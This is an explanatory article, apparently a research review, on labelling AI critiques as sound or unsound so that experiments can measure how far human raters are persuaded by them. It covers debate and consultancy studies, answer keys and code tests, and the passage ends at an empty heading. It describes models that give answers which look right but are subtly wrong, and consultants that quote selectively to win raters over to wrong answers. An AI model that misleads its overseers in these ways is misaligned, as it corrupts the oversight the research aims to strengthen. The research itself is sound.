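# Gold-labelled sets of sound and unsound critiques for experiments on human raters

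## What a labelled set of critiques is for

A gold-labelled set of critiques is a collection of objections to particular answers, programs or papers. An experimenter has labelled each objection in advance as sound or unsound. Researchers use these sets to study people who rate the output of AI systems. They show a rater the output with an objection, then use the labels to check whether the rater is persuaded by sound objections but not by unsound ones.

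Those ratings matter because developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to score well with it. *C2* (2026), a paper on building reward models, treats them as stand-ins for human judgement at scale. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other rewards, one from checking mathematics or code against a known solution and one from having another model grade open-ended work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), human preferences and rubrics are the two dominant training signals where no automatic check exists.

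Training a model on human ratings rewards the answers raters like, including those they like by mistake. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worried that a model might learn to produce answers that look good but are wrong in ways people tend to miss. They had a model write critiques for raters to read, which helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. But critiques can be wrong too. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to critique computer code and found that it sometimes described bugs that did not exist, which could lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

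One of their results is hard to interpret without labels. They ran the critic on answers that a first rater had called "flawless" and, where it reported a problem, asked people to check the answer again using the critique. In 24% of those cases, the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. Some of the gap may come from selection, since the critic had picked out the suspicious answers, and some from the critiques' influence on raters. Whether that influence was good depends on how many of the critiques were right, which the two percentages don't measure.

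### Rating before and after

In an invented reading quiz, the rater reads a story of several pages once and puts it aside. These lines appear near the end: "The nine o'clock ferry left on time. Marta missed it because she had gone back for her brother's coat, and she waited on the pier for the noon boat." The question is why Marta missed the nine o'clock ferry. An AI system answers, "She overslept."

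The experimenter shows the rater this answer and records the rater's score, say 7 out of 10. The rater then reads a critique and scores the answer again. The rater can go back to the story at any point, but doing so takes effort. The experimenter is interested in the change between the two scores.

The first score helps show whether the critique changed the rater's judgment. A rater who ends on 2 may have been persuaded by the critique, or may have remembered the coat all along and would have given a 2 anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 20 had people judge first and see the advice second. The reason was much the same: a final decision that matches the advice may only mean that the person already agreed with it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do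 Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people picked the true one of two statements 57.6% of the time after reading a debate between two AI systems, which sounds barely better than chance but was up from 41.3% before the debate.

The first score also shows which trials are informative. A rater who gave "She overslept" a zero at the start cannot lower the score when a good critique arrives. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the general rule that when the first judgement and the advice already agree, an experimenter can infer nothing about reliance. For critiques of answers, the informative trials are therefore those in which the rater first thought the answer fairly good.

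An experimenter can skip the first score by giving the critique to only one of two groups and comparing their average scores. Raters who are asked twice may cling to the number they wrote down first, and this design avoids that problem. But the experimenter then can't tell which individual raters the critique swayed.

### Sound, unsound and the two rates

A *critique* is a statement that a particular answer, program or paper has a particular fault, with or without reasons. It is *sound* if the fault exists and the reasons given for it are true. It is *unsound* if the fault does not exist, or if the reasons are false. The *gold label* is the verdict, "sound" or "unsound", that the experimenter treats as true when scoring raters. (Nothing guarantees that it is true.)

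A rater *accepts* a critique by saying that it is right, or by lowering the score by at least some amount that the experimenter fixed beforehand. These two signs of acceptance can come apart, as the quiz will show. Two rates follow:

- the sound-acceptance rate, *s* = sound critiques accepted ÷ sound critiques shown
- the gullibility rate, *g* = unsound critiques accepted ÷ unsound critiques shown

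*Discrimination* is the difference, *s* − *g*. It is 1 for a rater who accepts every sound critique and no unsound ones, 0 for a rater who accepts sound and unsound critiques at the same rate, and −1 for a rater who accepts every unsound critique and no sound ones.

Suppose three imaginary raters judge a set of ten sound and ten unsound critiques. Ada accepts all of them, Bruno accepts none, and Clara checks them against the story, though not always carefully.

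| Rater | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | *s* | *g* | *s* − *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bruno | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clara | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If the experimenter had left out the sound critiques and measured only gullibility, Bruno would have a perfect record and rank ahead of Clara, although no argument would ever get him to correct a mistaken score. Ada would still score badly. But suppose the unsound critiques were harder, so that Clara accepted five of the ten while still accepting nine of the sound ones, and another rater tossed a coin over every critique. Both would have a *g* of 0.5, and an experimenter who showed them only unsound critiques couldn't tell that Clara was the one responding to the quality of the arguments.

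In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 true or false, talked to an AI consultant that argued for an assigned side, and judged again. Among the sessions in which the consultant opposed the person's first answer, that answer was right in 140, and the consultant talked the person out of it in 50.7% of these (a rough *g*). The first answer was wrong in the other 83, and the person moved to the truth in 74.7% of these (a rough *s*). The gap of about 24 percentage points shows some discrimination, whereas *g* alone would suggest that people could be argued into anything. The gap was smaller among people with mainstream views on COVID-19 (77.5% against 60.5%) than among sceptics (72.1% against 39.1%), although the mainstream group had the higher *s*. These figures only approximate *s* and *g*, because Rahman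 and colleagues knew whether each claim was true but did not label the consultant's individual arguments.

The same experiment suggests that not every change of mind should be counted as persuasion. When the consultant *backed* a correct first answer, 10.4% of people dropped it, and when it backed a wrong one, 18.9% switched to the correct answer. Weak arguments may have put them off, or people may simply change their minds when asked twice. Changing an answer because of being asked twice inflates *g*, but it distorts *s* − *g* less, because the effect largely cancels out if it is equally common on both sides. A few trials with a second score and no critique in between would measure it.

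Researchers studying false news adopted the same design some years ago. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which people rated both true and false stories, and they call the difference between the two ratings "discernment". On average people told true from false well, and their errors leaned towards doubting true news, which a test with only false stories could not have shown. They also explain why discernment should not be reported alone. If one group believes 50% of true stories and 20% of false ones, and another believes 80% and 50%, discernment is 30 points in both, but the second group is far more credulous. For critiques, too, it is best to report *s* and *g* as well as the gap.

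Leaving out the sound critiques does the most damage when an experiment tests a way to reduce gullibility. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found across three countries that measures such as fact-checking also made people warier of accurate information. AI models show a similar effect. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist wrong arguments largely lost the ability to accept right ones. A training course that turned every Ada into a Bruno would lower *g* from 1 to 0 without changing discrimination.

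Some experiments measure degrees of belief instead of yes-or-no answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people for probabilities before and after a conversation with an AI system, and compared how far they moved towards the system's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. For critiques, the equivalent measure is the average fall in score after sound critiques minus the average fall after unsound ones. This keeps information that a yes-or-no cut-off discards, but a few people who make very large changes can dominate the average.

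### Right and wrong answers, good and bad critiques

A critique can be sound even when the answer it criticises is right. For example, a second answer to the quiz question might be, "She went back for her brother's coat, and then waited in a café for the noon boat." This correctly explains why Marta missed the ferry, but she waited on the pier, so a critique that pointed out this mistake would be sound.

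| Answer | Critique | Label | What a careful rater does with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: "She overslept" | "No, she had gone back for a coat." | Sound | Lowers it |
| Wrong: "She overslept" | "No, the ferry left early." | Unsound | Lowers it, for a different reason |
| Right: the coat, then the café | "She waited on the pier, not in a café." | Sound | Lowers it slightly or not at all |
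| Right: the coat, then the café | "The coat was her own, not her brother's." | Unsound | Keeps it |

The critiques about going back for a coat and about whose coat it was pose no problem. A rater who accepts the first and rejects the second ends up with better scores, and the experimenter can tell from the change in scores whether the rater accepted a critique.

The claim that the ferry left early is an awkward case because the answer is wrong, but not for the reason given, since the ferry left on time. Ada believes the critique and lowers her score. Clara checks the story and sees that the ferry was punctual, but she also notices the error about the coat and lowers her score by the same amount. From the scores alone, both women appear to have fallen for an unsound critique. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to ask them whether the critique is correct.

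The café critique causes the opposite problem. Clara agrees with it but barely changes her score, because the question was about the ferry. Her *s* goes down as if she had ignored a sound critique, even though she responded sensibly. How much she should change her score depends on what the scale measures. If the experimenter asked for the probability that the answer is correct, the café is irrelevant, but on a scale of overall quality it might justify taking off a point.

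Many experiments use *answer-derived labels*, where the experimenter labels a critique sound whenever the answer it attacks is wrong, and unsound whenever the answer is right. Under that rule the early ferry critique counts as sound and the café critique as unsound, the reverse of what the definitions require. The rule gives correct labels if a set contains no unsound critiques of wrong answers and no sound critiques of right ones, but someone has to read the critiques to check this.

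### Three things a label may certify

The problem with the ferry and the café arises because one label can stand for three separate judgements: that the fault exists, that the reasons given for it are true, or that it matters enough to change the rating. "Sound", as defined here, covers only the first two, so an experimenter who measures changes in score also needs a judgement of importance.

Researchers who grade critiques for a living, so to speak, have tended to pull these questions apart. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge criticisms of research papers in a fixed order: whether the issue exists, then whether it is significant, then whether the evidence offered is sufficient. (Sufficient evidence is close to true reasons, but not quite the same: a true reason can be too thin to establish anything.)

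*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives separate scores for how much of a critique is true, how well it refutes the claims it attacks, and how central those claims are. A critique can therefore be entirely true but trivial, or thoroughly refute a position despite making several false claims.

Their collection includes a real case like the early ferry. A mock argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the argument doesn't start from facts alone, because the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three expert raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1 for strength. Another critique makes the same objection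 but traces it to the second premise, since calling all of her moral beliefs true is itself a moral claim. All three raters gave it full marks for strength. The language model Claude Opus 4 missed the difference and gave the critique of the first premise an overall mark of 0.9.

Long critiques are also hard to label because they mix good points with bad ones. McAleese and colleagues imagine two critiques of the same faulty program. The first correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while the second lists two minor points, both true. Labelling either critique just sound or unsound would hide what a rater most needs to know. The practical solution is to split each critique into single objections before labelling, as Kim and colleagues did with the reviews in their study.

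Experimenters get their labels from four main sources: questions with known answers, programs that check other programs, deliberately planted flaws, and expert judgement. The sources differ in which of the three questions they settle. For instance, an experimenter who knows that Marta did not oversleep knows that the answer is wrong, but not whether a critic who objects to it has the ferry times right. If a sound critique is mislabelled as unsound, the experimenter will record a rater's good judgement as gullibility.

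## Critiques labelled by the known answer to a question

Once the answer to a question is known, labelling a critique by that answer takes almost no work, because nobody has to read the critique. Several well-known experiments on whether people can pick the better of two arguments use such labels, and many of them take their questions from one data set about long stories.

### A quiz with a checked key

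For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read texts of about 1,500 to 6,000 words and write ten questions on each, with four options per question. Most of the texts are old science-fiction stories.

Two sets of readers then tried each question. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to pick an option. Another three or five people read the whole text with no time limit. A question counts as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong, and 3,360 of the final 6,737 questions are hard.

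The unhurried readers also said whether one of the options was "the most correct", and which rejected option was the best *distractor*, meaning the most tempting wrong answer. Their typical agreement was 0.71 on the answers and 0.21 on the distractors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Pang and colleagues took the majority answer among careful readers as the gold label and never let the question writer's own answer break a tie. They threw out questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 88% of the original 7,620. The resulting key differs from the writer's own answer on about 4% of questions. When three new readers tried a sample of 367, their majority agreed with the key on 97.0% of the easy questions but only 89.1% of the hard ones. Some of those disagreements will be slips by the new readers and some will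 be mistakes in the key, but the agreement rates don't show how many are of each kind. The key certainly contains some mistakes, because *L-Eval* (2023), a test of language models on long documents, reuses 202 of the questions, and its makers corrected or deleted the faulty ones they found.

### Assigning the sides

To get arguments from a four-option question, an experimenter keeps the correct option and a good distractor, and has a person or an AI model defend each one. A rater who has not read the story sees both arguments and chooses an option. Because only two options remain, an argument for one is also a critique of the other, and the answer key labels both arguments.

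For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read the stories and write arguments of up to 500 characters, each with one to three quotations. They did not tell the writers which option was correct, so a writer defending a wrong option may have believed in it. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each rater they won over to a correct option and 50 cents for each they won over to a wrong one, because wrong options are harder to defend. They produced 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct options.

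The 194 raters had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it. They had the story alone, the story with quotations, or the story with quotations and arguments. About half the questions had a wrong option that had fooled most hurried readers and that unhurried readers had considered the best distractor. On these questions, raters were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 raters said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

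The writers in that experiment did not respond to each other's arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore had ten new writers attack the existing arguments one at a time. They told these writers to respond to the argument itself and not just support the other option, so the responses are critiques in the full sense. The raters were the more accurate half of a pilot group. They had up to five minutes per judgement, could consult the story, and could abstain.

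These raters judged once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments. They were right 72.8% of the time at first and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, and wrong 20.4% and then 20.7% of the time. Without any arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time on both occasions. None of these differences was statistically significant. The critiques could have changed nobody's judgement, or they could have changed equal numbers of judgements in each direction. Distinguishing these possibilities would require counting the changes separately for critiques of right answers and critiques of wrong answers.

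In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human writers with language models and gave the raters no access to the story. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, one defending the correct answer and the other the best distractor. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and the system used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. A tool marked quotations as verified if the words appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues kept only questions from the hard subset that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous.

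The human raters chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading a debate, 78% after a *consultancy*, in which a single model argued for whichever answer it had been given, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Much of the difference from the earlier null results may be because these raters did not have the story. Raters who know nothing about a text can learn a lot from a few genuine quotations, and 81% of those who filled in a feedback form said they relied mostly on the quotations.

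GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations old, but researchers still use the design of these experiments. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), two models defend opposite QuALITY answers before a judge model that sees only the transcript. Other researchers have used material other than stories. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the accuracy of people with mainstream views rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies. They had to make each debater keep to a line of argument that fitted its assigned side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same position. Their review of the field describes the results as mixed: debate helped in a 2023 New York University study and in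 Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the judge could not see the text, but has helped less reliably where the judge sees everything.

### Why raters chose the wrong answer

Human raters in Khan and colleagues' final experiment made 953 judgements and got 161 wrong. Their error rate was 22% after consultancies and 12% after debates. The researchers reviewed all 161 errors using the transcripts, the raters' written explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and tagged each error with one or more causes. The most common tags are below.

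| Cause of the wrong judgement | Share of wrong judgements after consultancies | Share after debates |
|---|---|---|
| Rater could not get key evidence out of a consultant defending a wrong answer | 74% | – |
| Rater went along with such a consultant despite no plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Rater misread something or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| The side defending the correct answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
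| That side did not properly answer its opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotations could hardly show that the correct answer was correct | 5% | 26% |
| The correct answer needed large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 4% | 14% |

With answer-derived labels, all 161 judgements count as rater errors, because the rater either accepted a case for a wrong answer or, after some consultancies, rejected a case for the right one. Only the second row describes gullibility in the ordinary sense, and it covers about one in seven of the consultancy errors. In two-thirds of the debate errors, the side with the correct answer failed to use evidence that would have helped it, so a rater who preferred the other side may have judged the arguments presented sensibly. Most of the consultancy errors are similar. A consultant defending a wrong answer could quote only the passages that suited it, and the rater had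 no access to the story to see what was left out.

The last row casts some doubt on the answer key. Khan and colleagues found that some of its answers depended on large guesses, even though every unhurried reader had agreed on them.

### From a wrong answer to a sound critique

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the most recent experiment to score critics by the known answer. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic (another instance of the same model) is free to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Because all the judges are AI systems, the results are not direct evidence about human raters. The measure of success combines the judge's ability to recognise right answers with its ability to recognise wrong ones. Compared with hearing only from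 the proposer, a debate with the critic raised this measure by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

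Elasky and colleagues count a critic as right if it disagrees with a wrong solution or agrees with a correct one. This is reasonable for their purpose, since they want to know how well the critic classifies solutions, but it is a much weaker label for the critique itself. The answer key can settle whether a critic is right to say "this answer is wrong", but not whether the reason it gives is sound. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a paper on a model that criticises its own reasoning, makes the same distinction when it evaluates the model's critiques. The verdict on a final answer can be checked directly, but the intermediate steps have no human labels, so the paper uses stand-in labels to evaluate them.

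One of Elasky and colleagues' transcripts shows how a wrong answer can attract a false reason. The problem asks how many points on a grid one must block for a given number *n*. When *n* is 0 the right output is 1, and the proposed program prints 4. The critic correctly said that the program failed at 0, but claimed that it would print 0. By the answer-derived rule this critique is sound. A rater who ran the program would find that the critic's account of it was false, and would have good grounds for rejecting the critique as stated. (The actual judge did neither. It invented a special case in the code that handled 0 correctly, and then declared the program right.)

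Nobody has counted how often critics are right for the wrong reason, but Elasky and colleagues report a related figure for judges. For the weakest pairing of models, between 30% and 75% of the judge's correct rejections, depending on the format, were "lucky", meaning that the judge had not done the work that would justify them. An AI model made those assessments and no human has checked them, so the range is only a rough guide, but it suggests that correct verdicts can often be reached without correct reasons.

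The reverse inference, that a critique is unsound because the answer is right, is safer when the critic claims the answer is wrong. The alleged fault then doesn't exist, so the critique is unsound even if its supporting facts are good. For instance, one critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot a line that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program would output −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. The key correctly labels that critique unsound. Across the experiment, critics objected to a correct solution in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates and in under 2% of the puzzle debates.

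A known answer can't show whether a critique is sound when the critique alleges a flaw that doesn't make the answer wrong. In a pilot on mathematics problems, a model reached the correct final number using a claim that the best possible sequence decreases in equal steps. The critic accepted the claim without verifying it. If the claim needed more support, a critique saying so would have been sound, but it would have been labelled unsound because the final number was correct. Elasky and colleagues dropped this kind of mathematics from their main experiments because the final number and the reasoning could merit different verdicts.

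Critiques of arguments have the same problem. The counter-argument writers in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment attacked a defence of an answer, and a right answer can have a poor defence. In one story an alien ship carries off some humans, and the question asks what the ship is mainly concerned about. The correct option is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the distractor replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The critic of the case for the correct option objected that it ignored the masters' ill intent and the fact that the ship was a trap, quoting a line about "rabbits in a snare". That is a fair objection to the argument, but the answer is still right. The same critique also called the masters "likely bounty hunters", a claim with much less support.

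Questions about stories pose a further difficulty, because the key only identifies the *most* correct option. An experimenter who picks the best distractor is looking for a wrong answer with good arguments in its favour. Another question asks what showed that Si Pond, a retiring space pilot, was humble. The key's answer is that he didn't realise he would be a celebrity in a smart bar, and the distractor is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer who defended the distractor accurately quoted the story to show that Si would have preferred a more tangible reward than the watch, and that he chose to retire on a small income rather than fly again for a larger one. A rater would be right to accept all of that. The weak part is the step from wanting little to being humble, and some readers will find it no weaker than the case for the key's answer. When Parrish and colleagues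 reviewed a sample of the two-turn arguments, they found a class of questions like this, often about mood or interpretation, that seemed "truly debatable" to a certain extent.

Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Elasky and colleagues examined a programming benchmark in which one task called for a series of dates, including the first and last day. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. A critic who predicted that a program returning ten dates would fail the test was right about the test, even though the program met the task's specification.

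In experiments with assigned sides, labelling errors are therefore likely to be more common among critiques labelled sound. The unsound labels are mostly correct, since each of those critiques claims that a right answer is wrong, and the exceptions come from debatable questions and faulty answer keys. But the critiques labelled sound include every false reason given for rejecting a wrong answer. A careful rater who rejects one of these critiques will appear to have rejected a good argument.

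### Better arguments for the right side

Even if every label were correct, the two groups of critiques might differ in ways unrelated to soundness. Parrish and colleagues tested for this in their two-turn study. Team members read four randomly chosen stories and rated every argument and counter-argument from 1 to 10, with two people rating each. On average, arguments for correct answers scored 7.5 and arguments for wrong answers scored 7.2. The gap was wider for counter-arguments, which averaged 7.9 when they supported the correct answer and 7.1 when they supported a wrong one.

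To be fair to arguments for wrong answers, Parrish and colleagues defined a high score as meaning that the rater could not think of a more convincing or appropriate argument for the same option. An argument for a wrong answer could therefore still earn a 10, but these arguments scored lower anyway. Parrish and colleagues point out that the gap may be partly an artefact. There are more ways to mislead than to be accurate, so a rater can more easily imagine a different misleading argument and mark the actual one down. The sample was also small, and two people rating the same argument typically differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points.

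Still, a gap of this kind would undermine the usual interpretation of *s* − *g*. If critiques of wrong answers tend to be better written, a rater who can't check any facts and simply sides with the better-written critique will accept more sound critiques than unsound ones. The experimenter will then record positive discrimination, even though the rater can't tell which critiques are sound.

The problem also arises with language models. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive overall. Models told to defend a wrong answer would also often concede, which largely reveals the label to the rater. Partly to reduce this, Khan and colleagues used the best distractor as the wrong answer and rewrote their instructions. With a single consultant instead of a debate, picking the most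 persuasive of many drafts helped defenders of wrong answers more. The same method of producing arguments can therefore favour either side, depending on the format.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the experiment's purpose. Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether debate leads people to the truth, and if true positions are easier to argue for, that would help it do so. An experimenter who wants to know whether raters respond to soundness has to hold constant how skilfully the critiques are argued, for example by matching sound and unsound critiques on style.

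### Checking the reasons

An answer-derived label can become a critique label only if someone who has read the whole story checks the critique. Khan and colleagues' quotation tool confirms that a quotation appears in the text, but it can't check whether the quotation supports the point or whether the next page contradicts it. Their misleading consultants relied on this limitation.

The checker should first split the critique into separate claims. In the story about the alien ship, the critique of the bounty-hunter answer claims that the story never mentions bounty hunters and that it never refers to the passengers as captives. A word search would mostly settle the first claim. The second is harder to check, because the critique quotes someone on board who fears that the aliens are "going to keep us". The story may never use the word "captives" but still describe passengers who are being held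 captive. An experimenter who had looked only at the answer key would have labelled the whole critique sound and missed this problem.

For each claim, the checker records the passage that bears on it and whether the claim is true, false or impossible to settle from the text. The checker can use the instructions Cooper and colleagues give their raters, who should try to verify a mathematical claim instead of guessing whether it is right, and may enter their degree of belief when an empirical claim is hard to verify. Truth and strength need separate columns, as in Cooper and colleagues' scoring, and a third column should record whether the fault would make the answer wrong or only untidy.

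It would help if the checkers did not know the key, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong will tend to read critiques of it generously. After the checking, the experimenter can compare the verdicts with the key and pull out the mismatches, such as a wrong answer attacked for a false reason. These are worth keeping in a separate group because they show whether a rater is following the reasons or has just worked out that the answer is wrong.

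The work is feasible for stories of this length. Pang and colleagues' untimed readers took 50 to 60 minutes to read a text, answer 20 questions about it and rate each question in three ways. Checking the critiques of one story would probably take somewhat longer, and each story needs at least two checkers. If both have read the whole text and still disagree about whether a reason is true, as they might well about Si Pond's humility, the critique should not get a gold label.

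## Critiques labelled by programs and test suites

In some tasks a short program can check a critique directly, so nobody has to infer the critique's label from the answer. The clearest examples are four artificial tasks in Saunders and colleagues' study of self-critiquing models. For each task, the researchers wrote one program to check whether an answer is right and another to check whether a critique of it is valid. They chose tasks in which critiques are easier to evaluate than answers.

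### Four tasks with exact labels

The first task is to add two six-digit numbers. A critique must identify a wrong digit in the answer by its position from the right and give its correct value. In one example, the question is 505579 + 900050, the answer is 1505629, and the critique claims that the sixth digit should be 4.

A program labels this critique by computing the true sum, 1405629, and making two comparisons. The sixth digit from the right is 5 in the answer and 4 in the true sum, so the fault exists. The critique's proposed value is also 4, so the correction is right. Two invented critiques of the same answer show why the program needs both comparisons.

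| Critique of 1505629 | Label from the known answer | Label from the program |
|---|---|---|
| "The sixth digit should be 4." | Sound | Sound |
| "The sixth digit should be 3." | Sound | Unsound: the digit is wrong, but 3 is not its correct value |
| "The fifth digit should be 1." | Sound | Unsound: the fifth digit is 0, as it should be |

An experimenter who knew only that the answer was wrong would label all three critiques sound. The early ferry critique exposed this mistake in the reading quiz, and here a few lines of code prevent it.

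The second task is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle consisting of a list of clauses with three conditions each. The solver must set every letter to true or false so that at least one condition in each clause holds. A critique names a clause that the answer fails to satisfy. One example names the clause "*g* is false, or *f* is true, or *a* is true". The answer had made *g* true and the other two false, so no condition holds and the critique is sound. The program can check this without solving the puzzle.

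In the third task, a model sorts words alphabetically, and a critique identifies a missing word, an extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order, such as "evolve" before "estimate". The fourth task uses pairs of multiple-choice questions about the same passage from RACE, a reading-comprehension collection. A critique identifies which question was answered wrongly and gives the right answer. The program checks the critique against the answer key, so any mistake in the key makes the label wrong.

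Saunders and colleagues used these tasks to train and test models, and did not show the critiques to human raters. An experimenter could do so, but raters can check a sum by hand, so accepting a false critique of one would mostly show a lack of effort. The critiques also give no reasons. If a critic added "because you forgot to carry the one", the program would not check that explanation, and the label would not cover the whole critique.

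### What a test can certify about a critique

Critiques of code can be more realistic, and a program can still check them. A test suite is a set of small checks that each run the code on some input and compare the result with the expected one. Code that passes every test behaves correctly on those inputs. If the code fails a correct test, it has a fault, though it may not be the one a critic named.

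To label a critique, an experimenter needs a test aimed at the fault the critique describes. The test should fail on the original code and pass after someone repairs only that fault. The failure shows that something is wrong, and the later pass shows that the cause was the described fault rather than something else, such as a missing file.

In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) made tests of roughly this kind from comments that human reviewers had left on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. One reviewer wrote that a function for checking the layout of an on-screen keyboard would crash on a list containing only the number 1, because the function assumed that every row was itself a list. The test runs the function on that list and checks that it returns "False" instead of crashing. This comes close to certifying the whole critique, because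 the test checks the reviewer's prediction about a particular input.

Testing a prediction like this can also show that a critique is unsound. If the critic says the code crashes on a certain input but it runs normally, the critique is false. A vaguer claim, such as "this will crash on malformed input", is much harder to refute, because an untried input might still cause a crash. An experimenter who needs both sound and unsound critiques should look for ones that name an input and an outcome.

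Few real review comments yield a test that runs the code. Zhang and colleagues started with 1,313 comments. A language model discarded those that did not raise a specific, verifiable issue, which left 595. For 481 of these, it then wrote a test that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. The final set has 234 comments, of which only 42, about 3% of the original 1,313, have a test that runs the code. The tests for the other 192 check whether the source text contains an expected change.

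A test that inspects the text of the source code can pass even when the critique behind it gives a false reason. In one project, a developer had stored a list of column names with a limit of 200 characters. The reviewer asked for a field type with no limit, because three names of 60 characters might not fit. The test checks the source for the unlimited type, so it fails before the change and passes afterwards. But those names total only 180 characters, and in Django, the project's web framework, the limit applies to each name separately. The change may still be an improvement, but the reviewer's reason is false, so the critique is unsound as defined here.

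Claude Code, an AI coding tool, correctly commented on the same line that names longer than the limit might fail to save, and it suggested a higher limit. The revised code failed the test because it did not contain the unlimited type. Zhang and colleagues see this as a strength of the test, since a higher limit does not remove the underlying problem. That makes sense if the aim is to reward reviews that lead to the best fix, but the test mislabels both critiques if it is used to judge soundness.

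In general, a comment's failure to match a test is weak evidence against it. The four AI review tools in the study led to code that passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests. But two people checked 92 of the tools' comments against the code and judged 77 of them useful, meaning that they pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement. Most of the comments concerned things that the human reviewers had not mentioned.

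*PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of historical bugs, has a stricter rule for evidence. An AI auditor checks every reference bug against the code as it stood before the fix. It can run that code and read the fix, but when it argues that a bug was never real, it may not cite what people wrote in commit messages, issues or pull requests. Under the same rule, someone labelling the column-name critique would have to work out whether three 60-character names fit.

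### Partial repairs

One test per critique is often too few. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that reads quantities from text. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, although it should accept only positive quantities. A developer then blocks negative numbers but forgets about zero. A test that uses only −3 now passes, even though the function still accepts zero.

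Alenezi measured the effect on 12 small Python programs, each with a review comment and six or seven hidden checks that define a full repair. The programs went through scripted histories of cosmetic edits, partial repairs, full repairs and relapses. Testing only the reviewer's example marked 37% of the versions that still had the fault as fixed. Three checks cut this to 11%, and five to 3%. Alenezi had designed the partial repairs to pass the reviewer's example, so the 37% is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary code, but the drop shows how much a few more checks can help.

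These histories also suggest a good way to study raters. A critique that is sound for the faulty version of the code is unsound for the fully repaired one, so an experimenter can show the same critique to two groups of raters, each with a different version. This rules out the possibility, which the debates about stories left open, that the sound critiques were just better written. The method depends on the repair being complete. If the "repaired" version still accepts zero and the tests miss it, the critique will be labelled "unsound" even though it is partly true, and a rater who accepts it because they noticed the zero will appear to have been fooled.

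Extra checks can't settle what an ambiguous comment means. Alenezi had an AI agent write a second set of checks from only the review comments and the original code. The two sets gave the same verdict in 92.8% of 1,284 assessments, and the 92 disagreements were concentrated in three programs whose comments were open to interpretation. One comment asked for a "dotted domain" in email addresses, and the two sets differed on whether the domain could end with a dot. Both sets probably came from the same family of AI models, so independent human authors might disagree more often.

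### Labelling by repair

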